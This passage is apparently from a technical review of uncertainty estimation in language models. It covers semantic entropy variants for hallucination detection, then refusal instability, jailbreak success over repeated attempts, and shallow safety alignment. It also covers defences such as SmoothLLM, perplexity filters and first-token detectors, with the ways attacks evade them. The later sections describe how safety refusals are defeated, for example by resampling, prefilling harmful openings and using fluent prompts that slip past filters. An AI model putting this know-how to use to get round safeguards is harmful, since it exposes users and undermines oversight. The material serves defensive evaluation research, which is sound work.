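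The researchers also relaxed the entailment test for the biographies, counting two answers as equivalent if at least one entailed the other and they didn't contradict each other. This rule would have put the BSkyB answers "1998" and "1 October 1998" in one cluster.

Semantic entropy detected false claims better than either asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true or using a version of P(True) for long texts. P(True) did slightly better only after the system had rejected the most suspicious 20% of claims. Most of the method's errors came from poorly targeted questions. The test used 150 claims from a single model, so it shows that the approach can work but provides little evidence of how well it works elsewhere.

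### The cost of sampling

Generating ten answers takes roughly ten times as much computation as generating one, and clustering them usually adds little. *Semantic Token Clustering for Efficient Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models* (2026) measured run times on Google search questions for six models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Semantic entropy took about 3% to 8% longer than sampled entropy without clustering. Clustering can take longer than generation if it runs on slower hardware. The experiments in *SENECA* (2026), a paper on estimating entropy from small samples, took 30 to 35 hours of GPU time for the language models and about three days on a CPU for the clustering.

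Sampling fewer answers saves money but makes the estimate less accurate. If a model outputs Paris with probability 0.9 and Lyon with probability 0.1, ten sampled answers will all be Paris 35% of the time. The discrete estimate is then 0, although the true entropy is 0.325 nats. If ten meanings are equally likely, the true entropy is 2.303 nats, but the average estimate from ten answers is about 1.77.

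*Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) confirms this underestimation at typical sample sizes on four datasets, using estimates from 100 answers as the reference. Its proposed correction accounts for meanings that have not yet appeared, but it can overestimate the entropy when a very rare meaning appears early. *SENECA* notes that no estimator of this kind of entropy is unbiased in general.

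If every estimate were too low by the same amount, the ranking of questions would stay the same, and so would the AUROC. Ties are a bigger problem, because in a small sample many questions have an estimate of exactly 0, and the score can't rank them against one another.

Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian (2025), in *Hallucination Detection on a Budget*, address this with Bayesian statistics. Their method starts from a prior belief about how probability might divide among the meanings and updates it with each answer. The score is the average entropy under the updated belief. If the number of possible meanings K is known, this average has an exact formula:

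E[SE] = ψ(1 + Kα + N) − Σ [(α + n(c)) / (Kα + N)] ψ(α + n(c) + 1)

Here N is the number of answers, n(c) is the number with meaning c, α is the weight of the prior, and ψ is the digamma function, which grows roughly like a logarithm. With two possible meanings and α = 1, nine answers with one meaning and one with the other give an estimate of 0.412 nats, compared with 0.325 for the plain estimate, which uses the observed shares directly. A single answer gives 0.5 nats, whereas the plain estimate is then always 0.

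The full method also uses the probabilities of the sampled strings. A meaning's probability must be at least the total probability of the distinct strings found for it so far, so even one sample can be informative. Suppose there are two possible meanings and only one answer has been sampled. If that answer has a probability of 0.95, the entropy can't exceed 0.199 nats. If it has a probability of 0.05, the entropy could take any value possible with two meanings. The number of meanings isn't known in advance, so the method averages over several possible numbers, weighting each by how often it occurred in a small training set. It can also keep sampling until the remaining uncertainty about the entropy is small enough, so hard questions get more samples than easy ones.

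On average across datasets, the Bayesian method needed 59% as many samples as the 2024 method to reach the same AUROC, or about six answers instead of ten. However, it requires string probabilities and a training set. Another option is a probe that predicts semantic entropy from hidden states, which does not need repeated sampling once it is trained.

### Unseen and imprecise answers

Dividing by the total probability of the sampled strings discards information about the strings that weren't sampled. Kunitomo-Jacquin and colleagues illustrate this with a question about whose coronation William Walton wrote *Crown Imperial* for. Five different sampled strings fall into four clusters. In one scenario the strings have a combined probability of 0.8, and in the other each string is half as likely, so the total is 0.4. After the division, the clusters have probabilities of 0.625, 0.125, 0.125 and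 0.125 in both scenarios, so the semantic entropy is 1.07 nats in both, even though the model would produce some other string 60% of the time in the second.

Their alternative, evidential semantic entropy, keeps this missing probability. It uses evidence theory, an extension of probability theory that can assign probability to a set of possibilities without dividing it among the members. The missing 0.2 or 0.6 goes to the set of all possible answers. The probability of an imprecise answer like "Queen Elizabeth", which could mean Elizabeth II or an earlier queen, goes to a set that contains both. The method then splits each set's probability equally among its members and computes the entropy, which is 1.27 nats for the first scenario and 1.52 nats for the second.

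The tests covered four question sets and ten models from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families, with five short answers per question. Against each of the seven other methods, evidential semantic entropy won significantly more of the 40 comparisons than it lost. The gains were modest. For Llama 2 7B and Falcon 40B Instruct, AUROC changed by between −0.003 and +0.026 relative to ordinary semantic entropy.

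A simpler score in the same study uses only the missing probability, with no clustering. It beat the full method on two of the four question sets for Llama 2 7B but did worse on all four for Falcon 40B Instruct. The probability of unseen answers is therefore informative, but not enough to replace comparing meanings.

The method doesn't extend easily to long answers. Any one paragraph has a tiny probability, so nearly all of the probability would count as missing whether or not the model could answer correctly. The method also requires the exact probability of each string, so it can't be used with most closed models.

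### When every answer agrees

If all the sampled answers fall into one cluster, semantic entropy is 0 whether they are right or wrong. *Semantic Energy* (Ma, Pan and colleagues, 2025) reports that in some datasets nearly half of such unanimous answers are wrong.

Their remedy is to use the model's logits in place of probabilities. Softmax keeps only the differences between logits, so two tokens with logits of 10 and 8 have the same probabilities, 0.881 and 0.119, as two tokens with logits of 2 and 0. Ma and colleagues argue that the overall level, which softmax discards, reflects how much relevant training the model has had. They define a token's energy as its negative logit, with low energy indicating confidence. They average the energy over the tokens of each answer, then add up the averages within each cluster and divide by the number of samples.

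They tested this on two open models, Qwen3-8B and ERNIE-21B-A3B, with one Chinese and one English question set. AUROC was 0.028–0.059 higher than with semantic entropy. For Qwen3-8B on TriviaQA, for example, it rose from 0.696 to 0.748. On questions where all the answers agreed, it rose from 0.5 to between 0.589 and 0.667.

The 0.5 is guaranteed, because a score that is always 0 cannot rank anything. Semantic entropy was the only baseline, so the study doesn't show that logits are necessary. Ordinary surprisal also varies between unanimous answers and might separate some of the right ones from the wrong ones. Energies from different models are not comparable, because the overall level of the logits is partly arbitrary. Adding 5 to every logit would change the energy but not the model's probabilities or answers.

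### Degrees of similarity

Ordinary clustering treats two answers as either identical in meaning or completely different. An answer that recommends running is closer in meaning to one that recommends swimming than to one that recommends surgery, but all three go into separate clusters.

*SeSE* (Zhao, Peng and colleagues, 2025) uses the entailment model's probabilities instead of its final label. It links each answer to every other, and weights each link by the probability of entailment plus half the probability of "neutral". If the entailment model gives 0.6 to entailment, 0.3 to neutral and 0.1 to contradiction, the weight is 0.75. An algorithm then arranges the answers in a tree of nested groups, such as running and swimming within exercise, and looks for the tree with the lowest structural entropy. Structural entropy measures how unpredictable a random walk along the links remains when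 the groups are taken into account. Answers with a clear nested structure score lower than disordered ones. Ordinary semantic entropy is a special case with a single layer of groups.

With ten answers per question, SeSE's average AUROC was 0.05 to 0.10 higher than semantic entropy's on four open models from the Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 families. SeSE reached most of its performance with about five answers. Zhao and colleagues also adapted it to long texts from DeepSeek-V3.1 and Gemini 3 Flash, which contained 7,407 claims in total, about a quarter of them false. On these claims, it beat a long-text version of discrete semantic entropy by 0.011 to 0.056.

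### Comparing final answers directly

If the answer is a number or a letter, no entailment model is necessary, because a program can extract the answer and check for an exact match. In *When Models Hesitate*, Arana, Carandang and colleagues (2026) call the entropy of these extracted answers "answer instability". They took five samples per prompt at a temperature of 0.7, on 130 prompts and four closed models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5).

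With five samples, entropy can take only a few values. Full agreement gives 0, a four-to-one split gives 0.500 nats, and a three-to-two split gives 0.673. Right answers mostly had an entropy of 0, while wrong ones spread widely around 0.5. The AUROC ranged from 0.643 for GPT-4o to 0.799 for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The paper reports that answer instability does about as well as semantic entropy (0.793 and 0.766 for GPT-4o-mini, for example). But the paper's version of semantic entropy also forms clusters by exact match, so the two measures are almost the same by design. The result supports exact matching for structured answers, but it doesn't show that comparing meanings is unnecessary for free text.

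Instability's AUROC also varied by task. It was 0.963 on prompts with a formatting rule, such as a request for a sentence without digits, compared with 0.656 on multiple-choice questions and 0.680 on maths problems. The formatting result needs careful interpretation because the extracted "answer" is whether the response obeyed the rule, so the program has already identified the wrong responses before it calculates any entropy.

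### Comparisons with other methods

The experiments by Zhao and colleagues are also a useful check on the 2024 results because they use newer models and similar question sets. The table gives the average AUROC over five question sets. SelfCheckGPT scores an answer by how consistent it is with other samples.

| Model | Length-normalised entropy | Semantic entropy | P(True) | SelfCheckGPT | SeSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
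| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.83 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.83 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.80 |

Semantic entropy has no advantage over length-normalised entropy on two of the four models, and its average lead is about 0.03, compared with 0.10 in the 2024 test. P(True) beats semantic entropy on the three smaller models but not on the largest, which doesn't fit the expectation that P(True) would gain with size. Zhao and colleagues had a reason to show that their own method was better, but not to favour the other baselines over semantic entropy.

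*A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) compared 24 methods that need only a model's text output, on four models and four dataset settings. No method was best in every case. Methods that compare candidate answers generally did well, as did methods that combine several signals, such as the model's stated confidence and agreement between samples.

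Semantic entropy may work poorly on very small models. *HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026) tested six detectors on 600 answers from four models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. Semantic entropy tended to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones, the reverse of what it should be. The best method, which asks the model to evaluate its own answer, reached an AUROC of only 0.688. The study had just 50 questions per subject area, and the rate of false answers differed up to 37-fold between areas. Pooling such different areas can distort an AUROC, so the reversal needs to be confirmed on a larger test.

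## Uncertain refusals and their use in jailbreak design

For safety purposes, the simplest way to group a model's answers is into two clusters, refusals and everything else. Each request then has a refusal probability r, which depends on the model, the wording and the sampling settings. The entropy over the two clusters is:

H(r) = − r ln r − (1 − r) ln(1 − r)

The entropy is 0 if the model always refuses or never does, and it peaks at 0.693 nats when the refusal rate r is 0.5. A model that refuses a request 98% of the time has the same entropy, 0.098 nats, as one that refuses it 2% of the time. Entropy therefore measures how unstable the decision is, but not whether the model usually refuses.

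The same problem arises with more than two clusters. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful requests to four open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered each request 20 times, with five random seeds at each of four temperatures, and a judge model labelled the answers as refusals, partial answers or full compliance. A request for a copyrighted passage got 10 refusals, 7 partial answers and 3 full ones. A request for harmful instructions got 3, 9 and 8. The entropies are nearly equal, at 1.00 and 1.01 nats, although the first request was refused half the time and the second only 15% of the time.

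### Single tests and repeated attempts

Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of Larsen's requests got more than one kind of answer over the 20 runs. With the temperature fixed at 1, changing only the seed changed the label for 13% to 24% of requests.

Some of this variation comes from the labels. On average across the models, 24.9% of requests changed label, but only 11.4% did if partial answers counted as refusals. The judge was also inconsistent, giving mixed labels to 9 of the 154 requests for which Qwen 2.5 7B gave five identical answers at temperature 0. The instability was greatest where the rules are unclear. Larsen called a request unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 answers had the same label, which was true of 89% of the 112 copyright requests and none of the 15 about self-harm.

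Safety benchmarks often test each request once. For Llama 3.1 8B, the label of a single answer matched the most common label among 20 answers to the same request 92.5% of the time, and the majority label of ten answers matched it 97.8% of the time. But the most common label doesn't show rare failures, since a request with 19 refusals and one harmful answer counts as refused.

Rare failures matter because an attacker can repeat a request. If a model refuses a request 98% of the time, a single test will almost always miss the failure, but the probability of at least one non-refusal in 100 independent attempts is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 0.867.

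An answer that isn't a refusal may still be harmless. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 2 7B Chat 50 harmful requests, keeping the original wording and their software's default temperature. When they sent each request once, the model refused all 50. When they sent each one 100 times, every request got at least one answer without a stock refusal phrase. A judge model that checked for specific and convincing content found a harmful answer for only half of the requests, and one of the researchers estimated about 42% from an informal reading. Some of the other answers were incoherent text containing words from the request.

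The gap can be much larger. One type of jailbreak in the same study had a success rate of 96.0% when every answer without a refusal phrase counted as a success, but 2.7% when the content judge rated the answers. In a sample of 50 of these answers, 31 only restated the request.

Judging errors also accumulate over repeated attempts. A judge that wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers has about a 63% chance of flagging at least one in a set of 100 harmless answers. The informal reading mostly matched the content judge's results, so errors are less likely to explain the whole 50%, but nobody has validated the judge on this task.

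### Why the first few tokens matter

In many models, refusal depends heavily on the first few tokens of the answer. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) calls this "shallow safety alignment". On a test set of 330 harmful requests, Llama 2 7B Chat began 96.1% of its answers with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

The base model, which has had no safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of these requests. When the researchers began its answers with a refusal phrase, the rate fell to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase. The base model could already continue a refusal, so safety training could achieve most of its effect by changing the opening words of the answer.

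Qi and colleagues compared the next-token distributions of the safety-trained and base models along the text of harmful answers. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between them was much higher at the first few tokens than later on. Suppose safety training cuts the probability of a harmful opening from 0.5 to 0.001 but leaves the probability of continuing it at 0.9. The total probability of a harmful answer falls from 0.45 to 0.0009, but if the harmful opening does appear, the model still continues it 90% of the time.

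Qi and colleagues suggest two causes. People writing training examples have no natural reason to write an answer that starts harmfully and then turns into a refusal. In reinforcement learning, the model is scored on its own answers, and once it has learned to open with a refusal, it rarely produces a harmful opening that could be penalised.

Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, add a third, which follows from how training works. The usual loss is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives the correct token, and its slope with respect to that token's logit is p − 1. When p is 0.1, the slope is −0.9 and training changes the model a lot, but when p is 0.99, the slope is −0.01 and training changes it very little. Once a refusal has begun, the base model already predicts the rest fairly well, so most of the learning happens at the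 start.

Their measurements support a weaker version of this argument. In Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, the probability of the next token rose sharply after the opening, but to roughly 0.5 rather than close to 1. That would leave a slope of about −0.5, so later tokens still provide a substantial training signal. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of safety evaluation, warns that the evidence for shallow alignment comes from selected models and settings. That evidence doesn't show that safety as a whole is a filter added on top of an otherwise unchanged model.

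### When a defence adds noise

If a model's refusal is borderline, a small change to the prompt might determine whether the model refuses. Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026), in *Breaking the Assumptions*, found a possible example of this in an audit of six jailbreak defences on six open models of 14 to 35 billion parameters. One defence, SmoothLLM, makes several copies of a prompt (ten in this audit), randomly changes some characters in each, generates an answer to every copy and follows the majority. Its designers intended it for machine-optimised strings that stop working when a few characters change. The audit used 100 fluent jailbreak prompts, which don't depend on exact characters.

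Microsoft's Phi-4 gave harmful answers to 24 of the 100 prompts without a defence and to 38 with SmoothLLM. Pratap and colleagues hypothesise that SmoothLLM's noise leaves the request's meaning intact but disturbs the surface text on which the model learned to refuse. Borderline refusals may not survive this, though firm ones do. If they are right, more noise should make Phi-4 give more harmful answers, but the audit tested SmoothLLM at only one noise level.

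The evidence for the increase itself is weak. Its p-value is about 0.03, and the audit made 30 such comparisons between models and defences without correcting for their number. Chance alone would be expected to produce about one result this extreme.

The comparison also mixes two changes, noise and voting, because the undefended model answered each prompt once while SmoothLLM used a majority vote. Voting pushes probabilities towards 0 or 1. If a model gives a harmful answer 70% of the time, more than half of ten independent answers will be harmful about 85% of the time. If it gives one 30% of the time, this happens about 5% of the time. Voting can therefore raise the overall success rate even without noise, if enough prompts start above 50%.

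Two other defences that vote over altered copies also raised Phi-4's rate, to 36% and 32%, while the two that don't vote lowered it. This pattern fits either explanation, and a vote over ten unaltered copies would help distinguish between them.

Attackers can also exploit borderline refusals. *Furina*, a paper at the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, reports a jailbreak designed to make refusals unstable. The paper found that output uncertainty rises on such inputs while internal safety signals fall, and it gives this as the reason detection-based defences fail against sophisticated attacks.

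### Training refusals beyond the opening

One defense is to train the model to break off a harmful answer and refuse. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on 256 harmful requests paired with refusals. Half of the time, they placed the first 1 to 100 tokens of a harmful answer before the refusal. They also included ordinary requests with the model's original answers to keep the model useful.

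The table shows attack success rates before and after this training. HEx-PHI is the set of 330 requests described above, and AdvBench and MaliciousInstruct are two other public sets of harmful requests.

| Attack | Test set | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 5 tokens of a harmful answer supplied | HEx-PHI | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| First 40 tokens supplied | HEx-PHI | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Machine-optimised suffix | HEx-PHI | 36.5% | 18.4% |
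| Machine-optimised suffix | AdvBench | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Varied sampling settings | HEx-PHI | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| Varied sampling settings | MaliciousInstruct | 84.3% | 1.0% |

After the training, supplying the start of a harmful answer rarely worked, though this attack closely resembles the training examples. Optimised suffixes still worked nearly a fifth of the time. The model became only slightly less useful, with its win rate in a standard comparison with an older OpenAI model falling from 51.8% to 49.5%.

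The sampling results matter most when an attacker can try repeatedly. Suppose a model fails to open with a refusal 2% of the time but recovers in 90% of those cases. Such a model gives a harmful answer in 0.2% of attempts. Over 100 attempts, the probability of at least one harmful answer is 18%, compared with 87% if the model never recovers.

Later work extends the effect of training further into the answer. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares a staged training schedule with standard direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Across three models, the staged schedule raised the average suppression of unsafe tokens at positions 20 to 100 from 3.3 to 9.0 on the paper's scale. The paper credits this increase for the models' better resistance to attackers who supply the start of an answer. Lyu and colleagues propose training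 the model to return to a refusal after harmful text at any point in an answer.

*ShallowDefend* (2026) instead trains the model to assess the request first, then commit to a decision, and then write its reply. The differences produced by training are spread over the assessment and peak near the decision token. When the researchers overwrote the decision, the reply could become either safer or less safe, so the decision influences what follows. For a model like this, entropy at the first output token would be a poor predictor of refusal, and a measurement at the decision token would be more useful.

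Partway through an answer, the method in *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserts the special tokens that normally open the assistant's turn and reads the model's hidden states at those tokens. These states separated harmful from harmless text more clearly as the answer went on, while the hidden states at the answer's own tokens gave a much weaker signal. A model's hidden states can therefore contain information that its text is harmful even while the model continues to write it.

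### Training for consistency across wordings

Consistency training teaches a model to treat a jailbreak like the plain request inside it. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) describes two forms. The output-level form uses the model's own answer to the plain request as the training target for the jailbreak prompt. The activation-level form trains the model to have similar internal activations on both prompts.

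*Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) compares the two on five reasoning models. The activation-level form held up better against jailbreaks adapted to the defence. When the researchers replaced the trained model's reasoning with reasoning from the undefended model that ended in a decision to comply, the trained model changed course and refused.

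A model can be consistent across wordings without refusing reliably. If it refuses both the plain request and the jailbreak version 90% of the time, it still fails once in ten attempts. The quality of the target answers also matters. If a model refuses 98% of plain requests and researchers sample one target for each of 100 requests, about two targets will not be refusals. Training will teach the model to repeat those failures unless the researchers remove them.

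### Measuring risk over many attempts

To predict the results of repeated attempts, evaluators need to know how the success probability varies between requests. Suppose attacks on a set of requests succeed 2% of the time on average. If every request has the same 2% probability, 100 attempts per request will succeed at least once on about 86.7% of the requests. If the model always answers 2% of the requests and never answers the rest, that share stays at 2% however many attempts the attacker makes.

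Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, model this variation with a beta distribution, a flexible family of distributions over probabilities. One of its parameters, α, controls how many requests have a success probability close to 0. When the number of attempts is large, the success rate after N attempts follows approximately from the rate after a smaller number n:

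ASR(N) ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR(n)) × (n / N)^α

If half of the requests have produced a harmful answer after 100 attempts and α is 0.5, the formula predicts 84% after 1,000. If α is 0.2, it predicts 68%. The lower α means more of the remaining requests are very hard to break.

From 100 attempts per request, Feng and colleagues predicted the success rate at 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.66 percentage points according to their abstract, or 1.25 according to their introduction. A simpler baseline had an error of 12.04 points. They also found that the ranking of attacks can change with the number of attempts. Against GPT-4.1-mini, one attack was less successful than another on the first try but overtook it by the fifteenth. The prediction applies only to the attack, model, judge and set of requests that produced the data.

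Evaluators also have to decide what counts as success over several attempts. *The Great Pretender* (2026) counts a request as broken only if every attempt succeeds. If each of three independent attempts has a 50% chance of success, the request has a 12.5% chance of being counted as broken under this rule, compared with 87.5% if one success is enough. The stricter rule measures how reliable an attack is, but counting any success is more relevant to safety when a single harmful answer is enough to do damage.

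Nguyen and colleagues recommend testing the unmodified request with the same number of attempts as the jailbreak. Otherwise a jailbreak that gets 25 attempts may look effective because the unmodified request got only one. They also recommend publishing the success rate at several numbers of attempts and checking the judge against human labels.

### Limits on sampling, attempts and log-probabilities

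A provider that controls the temperature can lower it to make answers more stable. In Larsen's tests, the label changed with the seed for an average of 19.4% of requests at a temperature of 1 and 7.8% at 0. But lowering the temperature makes the more likely option even more likely, so it helps only if the model already leans towards refusing. Suppose the whole decision depends on one token with two options, refuse or comply. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 raises a refusal probability of 98% to 99.96%, and the chance of at least one non-refusal in 100 attempts falls from 87% to 4%. A refusal probability of 40%, however, falls to 31%.

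Limiting the number of attempts works for any refusal probability. If a model refuses 98% of the time, five attempts have a 9.6% chance of producing at least one non-refusal. If an attacker can spread 50 attempts over ten accounts, the chance is 64%, so the limit depends on the provider recognising that the attempts are related. Limits have no effect on open models, which attackers can run on their own computers.

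Withholding log-probabilities makes borderline refusals harder to find. An attacker who can see them can learn from one request that a non-refusal has a 2% chance at the first token. An attacker who sees only text needs about 34 attempts for an even chance of seeing a non-refusal at least once. Withholding log-probabilities and capping attempts therefore reinforce each other, since an attacker without the probabilities needs more attempts. But without the probabilities, outside researchers can't measure token entropy, and a cap on attempts makes it harder for them to estimate refusal rates by sampling.

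## Detecting jailbreaks from prompt perplexity and the first output tokens

A provider that hides log-probabilities from its users can still use them to screen requests. Some detectors add little computation to what the model already does. Perplexity filters measure how improbable the prompt is, while output-based detectors measure the model's uncertainty at the start of its answer.

### Perplexity of the prompt

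A perplexity filter uses a language model to measure a prompt's perplexity and blocks the prompt if the value exceeds a threshold. Alon and Kamfonas proposed such a filter in 2023 against GCG, an attack that appends a machine-optimised string to a harmful request. These strings look like random fragments of words and code. According to a summary by Pratap and colleagues, nearly 90% of them had a perplexity above 1,000, which means an average surprisal above 6.9 nats per token. Some harmless prompts also exceed the threshold, so Alon and Kamfonas added a small trained classifier that uses both perplexity and prompt length.

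Perplexity depends on the average surprisal across the prompt, so a long fluent passage can hide a short garbled one. If a prompt has 20 ordinary tokens with a surprisal of 3 nats each and 20 garbled ones with 9 nats each, its perplexity is 403. With 180 ordinary tokens and the same 20 garbled ones, it falls to 37. Scoring a short sliding window instead of the whole prompt avoids this problem.

Measuring perplexity in windows doesn't help against attacks that are fluent throughout. Candogan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Single-pass Detection of Jailbreaking Input in Large Language Models*, tested a filter whose threshold was the highest perplexity among plainly worded harmful requests. On Llama 2 7B Chat, it caught 98.6% of GCG prompts but none from AutoDAN, an attack that uses a genetic algorithm to produce readable text. It wrongly flagged 0.25% of general instructions and 3.55% of short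 factual questions.

On Vicuna 13B, an open chat model from 2023, the filter caught 75% of GCG prompts and again missed every AutoDAN prompt. It also caught all 150 prompts from PAIR, in which a second language model rewrites the request. The PAIR result is puzzling because the same paper lists PAIR among the attacks that avoid perplexity filters.

Perplexity does better at detecting AutoDAN when measured by AUROC. *LLM Jailbreak Detection for (Almost) Free!* (Chen, Xia and colleagues, 2025) reports values of 0.70 to 0.82 on six open models. Both results can be right, since AutoDAN prompts could have somewhat higher perplexity than harmless ones and still fall far below a threshold set for garbled text.

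Perplexity had an AUROC below 0.03 against Cipher, an attack that conducts the conversation in a supposed code and includes worked examples. This means that Cipher prompts almost always had lower perplexity than harmless ones. They follow a fixed format, which makes them more predictable than ordinary chat. Blocking prompts with very low perplexity as well would catch them, but it might also block harmless text that follows a template.

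The August 2026 audit by Pratap and colleagues also tested a perplexity filter. Running the same 100 fluent prompts on the six models at five thresholds gave 3,000 records. The filter flagged none of them, including the 346 that were successful jailbreaks. The records aren't independent, because each prompt appears 30 times. With 100 distinct prompts, zero detections are compatible with a true detection rate of up to about 3%.

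The success rates in this part of the audit are harder to interpret. Phi-4's rate of harmful answers fell from 24% to 11% with the filter, even though the perplexity detector never triggered. A separate heuristic based on token ratios filtered 803 records and may explain the drop. But Gemma 4's rate rose from 0% to 5%. The filter can only block prompts, so it can't have caused that increase, and the answers must also have varied between runs.

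Pratap and colleagues conclude that no perplexity threshold would work, because the attacks' perplexity is at or below the range for harmless prompts. They give no perplexity values for harmless prompts, so readers can't check how much the two ranges overlap. Still, the result is consistent with Alon and Kamfonas's warning that their own method fails on prompts written by people.

### Confidence in the first token

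Chen and colleagues look at the model's output instead. They argue that a jailbreak either makes the model's instruction-following training conflict with its safety training or uses a kind of input that safety training didn't cover. In both cases, they expect the model to be less certain how to begin its response. Their detector flags a prompt if the probability of the most likely first token, which they call confidence, falls below a threshold.

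Two adjustments are meant to increase the difference between jailbreaks and harmless prompts. The first adds a short instruction before the prompt, such as "You are a good Assistant." The second changes the temperature used for the score, which can change how two prompts rank. In an example from the paper, one prompt produces logits of 10, 9 and 1, and another produces 10, 8 and 8. At a temperature of 1, their top probabilities are 0.73 and 0.79, so the first prompt looks more suspicious because its top probability is lower. At a temperature of 2, the probabilities are 0.62 and 0.58, so the second prompt looks more suspicious.

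The table shows AUROC with temperature scaling alone and with both adjustments.

| Model | AutoDAN, temperature only | AutoDAN, both | Cipher, temperature only | Cipher, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.887 | 0.958 | 0.964 | 0.990 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.890 | 0.921 | 0.984 | 0.991 |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.171 | 0.796 | 0.797 | 0.863 |
| Vicuna 13B | 0.047 | 0.937 | 0.303 | 0.888 |
| Guanaco 7B | 0.708 | 0.895 | 0.491 | 0.830 |
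| Guanaco 13B | 0.771 | 0.747 | 0.472 | 0.822 |

An AUROC of 0.047 means that Vicuna 13B was more confident on the jailbreak than on the harmless prompt in about 95% of pairs, the opposite of what the method assumes. Adding one sentence to the prompt reversed the ranking and raised the AUROC to 0.937. Changing the temperature had much less effect. For Vicuna 7B, it raised the AUROC on AutoDAN only from 0.162 to 0.171, while adding the sentence alone raised it to 0.786.

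Chen and colleagues suggest that the added instruction influences the answer to a harmless prompt but gets little attention next to a jailbreak. An attribution analysis on Vicuna 7B supports this, since the instruction contributed more to the first token on harmless prompts than on jailbreaks. If they are right, the detector mostly measures whether the rest of the prompt reduces the influence of a short instruction, not how uncertain the model is about refusing. A long harmless prompt with many instructions of its own might have the same effect.

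A second version replaces the sentence with a learned vector, trained to make the first-token distribution flat on jailbreaks and sharply peaked on harmless prompts. On Vicuna 7B, this raised the AUROC from 0.796 to 0.997 for AutoDAN, which was in the training data, and from 0.863 to 0.931 for Cipher, which wasn't. Training created the low confidence on jailbreaks, so a high AUROC doesn't show that jailbreaks naturally make the model uncertain.

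The detector adds almost no processing time. Llama 2 took 396 seconds to process a set of harmless prompts with the detector and 394 without it. SmoothLLM, which needs ten answers per prompt, took 1,568 seconds. The main tests compared jailbreaks only with harmless prompts, so the detector may be detecting the harmful topic rather than the jailbreak.

### A classifier on the first five tokens

Single-Pass Detection, which Candogan and colleagues propose, uses more of the distribution. It records the negative log probability of each of the 50 most likely tokens at each of the first five output positions, which gives 250 numbers per prompt. A support vector machine then uses these numbers to label the prompt as an attack or harmless. This type of classifier looks for the boundary with the widest margin between two groups of training examples. "Single-pass" means that the model answers the prompt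 only once, although producing five tokens takes five steps.

OpenAI's interface returned only the five most likely tokens for the closed models in the study, so the researchers used 25 positions instead. The table shows the percentage of prompts flagged. A dash means the main comparison for that model didn't include the attack.

| Model | GCG | AutoDAN | PAIR | Harmless instructions | Harmless questions |
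|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 99.8 | 100 | – | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3 | 98.0 | – | 85.0 | 2.3 | 1.9 |
| Vicuna 13B | 99.0 | 95.8 | 79.3 | 12.5 | 11.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | 71.0 | 98.0 | – | 13.0 | 7.6 |
| GPT-4 | 60.0 | 100 | – | 10.0 | 9.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 96.3 | – | 71.0 | 16.5 | 10.8 |

Some of these figures come from very few attacks, such as 15 GCG prompts for GPT-4 and 20 PAIR prompts for Llama 3. The test may also be easier than it looks, because the same GCG suffix could appear in both the training and test sets with different requests. No full prompt appears in both sets, but the researchers' 2,042 GCG prompts contain only 551 distinct suffixes.

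The classifier needs very little training data to detect attacks on Llama 2. With one example of each attack, it caught 96.6% of attacks and flagged 0.3% of harmless prompts. On Vicuna, the same amount of data let it catch 76.3% of attacks, and it flagged 23.1% of harmless prompts.

The method's main weakness is that it often misses kinds of attack it was not trained on. When trained only on GCG attacks against Vicuna, it caught 98% of GCG prompts, 5% of PAIR prompts and none from AutoDAN. When trained only on AutoDAN, it caught 98.5% of AutoDAN prompts and none from GCG or PAIR. It did better when the new attack was similar to the one it was trained on. When trained only on PAIR, it caught 84% of PAP prompts, which also use a language model to rephrase the request persuasively.

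The classifier trained on GCG caught no AutoDAN prompts, which suggests that it learned the patterns of particular attack families rather than a change in the output distribution that all jailbreaks share. Candogan and colleagues point out that retraining takes only a few seconds, but a provider first needs examples of the new attack.

The classifier can also wrongly flag harmless prompts of a kind it did not see in training. For Vicuna, it flagged 67.6% of the prompts in a set of harmless programming tasks. Adding 200 of these tasks to the training data cut the rate to 8.6%. For Llama 2, the rate was only 0.2% even without the extra examples.

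### Relevance-weighted surprisal over ten tokens

SENTRY, the detector by Rubenbauer and colleagues, needs no examples of attacks to set its threshold. The model generates ten tokens greedily, and a keyword search checks whether they contain a refusal. If they don't, SENTRY computes TokenSAR, the weighted surprisal described earlier, and flags the answer if the score exceeds the 75th percentile of scores on harmless prompts.

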